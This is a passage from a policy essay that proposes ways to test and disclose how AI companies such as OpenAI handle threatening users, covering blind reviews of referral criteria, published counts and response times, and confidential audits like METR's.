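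The looser criteria are much harder to check. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the attacker's account if it discovered the account today. The company made that judgement after learning that the user had killed eight people, which makes the warning signs look far more obvious. In a fair test, reviewers who did not know what happened next would apply the new criteria to perhaps 100 old cases, with names removed, in which OpenAI had banned the account but not referred it. An outside expert would then compare their decisions with the original ones. If the reviewers referred 15 of the 100, that would show that the new criteria change decisions, whereas no referrals would mean that only the wording had changed.

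Testers could check whether OpenAI catches banned users who return by getting themselves banned and then trying to come back. They would need the company's permission, because otherwise they would be breaking its rules and taking reviewers' time away from real threats. OpenAI could agree to the test without telling its reviewers when it would happen.

February 2027, a year after the letter, is a reasonable time to fill in the table again.

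### Does openness help attackers?

Companies can object that publishing their procedures would help attackers. This is true of some details, such as guards' shift times, the blind spots of cameras and the exact phrases that trigger a review, and these should stay private. Wang and colleagues accept that full openness about the security of model weights could weaken it, but they point out that at least one company had published enough to satisfy each of the three indicators, so the silent companies could probably have disclosed more at little risk.

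A company may keep details secret to stop attackers, to withhold information from competitors, or to avoid embarrassment. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's November assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That may be a good reason, but it concerns competitors rather than attackers. If a company cites only "security", outsiders can't tell which of these motives it has.

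A developer could publish counts of cases while disclosing very little sensitive detail. The counts could cover how many conversations its software flagged, how many a person reviewed, how many it referred to the police and how many of those concerned its own staff. A company with only one insider case might reveal an investigation to the suspect by publishing the exact number, so it could write "fewer than five". A company that expects criticism for a high number may also look less hard for threats. According to a summary by PulseAugur, a news aggregator, METR has acknowledged in its proposals for disclosing AI risks that developers might similarly avoid discovering risks they would have to report. METR's suggestions include sharing some information only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries.

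Response times are more informative than counts, provided that the company includes the slow cases. Suppose it refers nine threats to the police, eight within two hours and one after four days. The median is at most two hours, which sounds excellent but hides the one case that might have ended in a shooting. Publishing the slowest time as well would reveal the delay. If the slow cases all fell at weekends, the company could leave out the days of the week until it had hired more weekend staff, so that attackers wouldn't learn when it responds slowly.

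A confidential audit with public conclusions suits material that is dangerous to publish. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot of this kind, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. METR stated publicly that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. An audit of threat handling could work the same way. So that readers don't have to rely on the company's word, the auditor would need the right to choose which files to read, to publish an unfavourable conclusion, and to disclose whether the company had removed anything important.

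Delaying publication can solve much of the problem for the rest. A company can describe an intrusion after fixing the flaw that allowed it, and publish a rule after replacing it. OpenAI could start with the referral criteria it used in June 2025. It might need to cut parts that overlap with the current criteria, but an attacker would gain little from criteria that reviewers no longer apply. Publishing the old criteria would give outsiders something to compare the new ones with.
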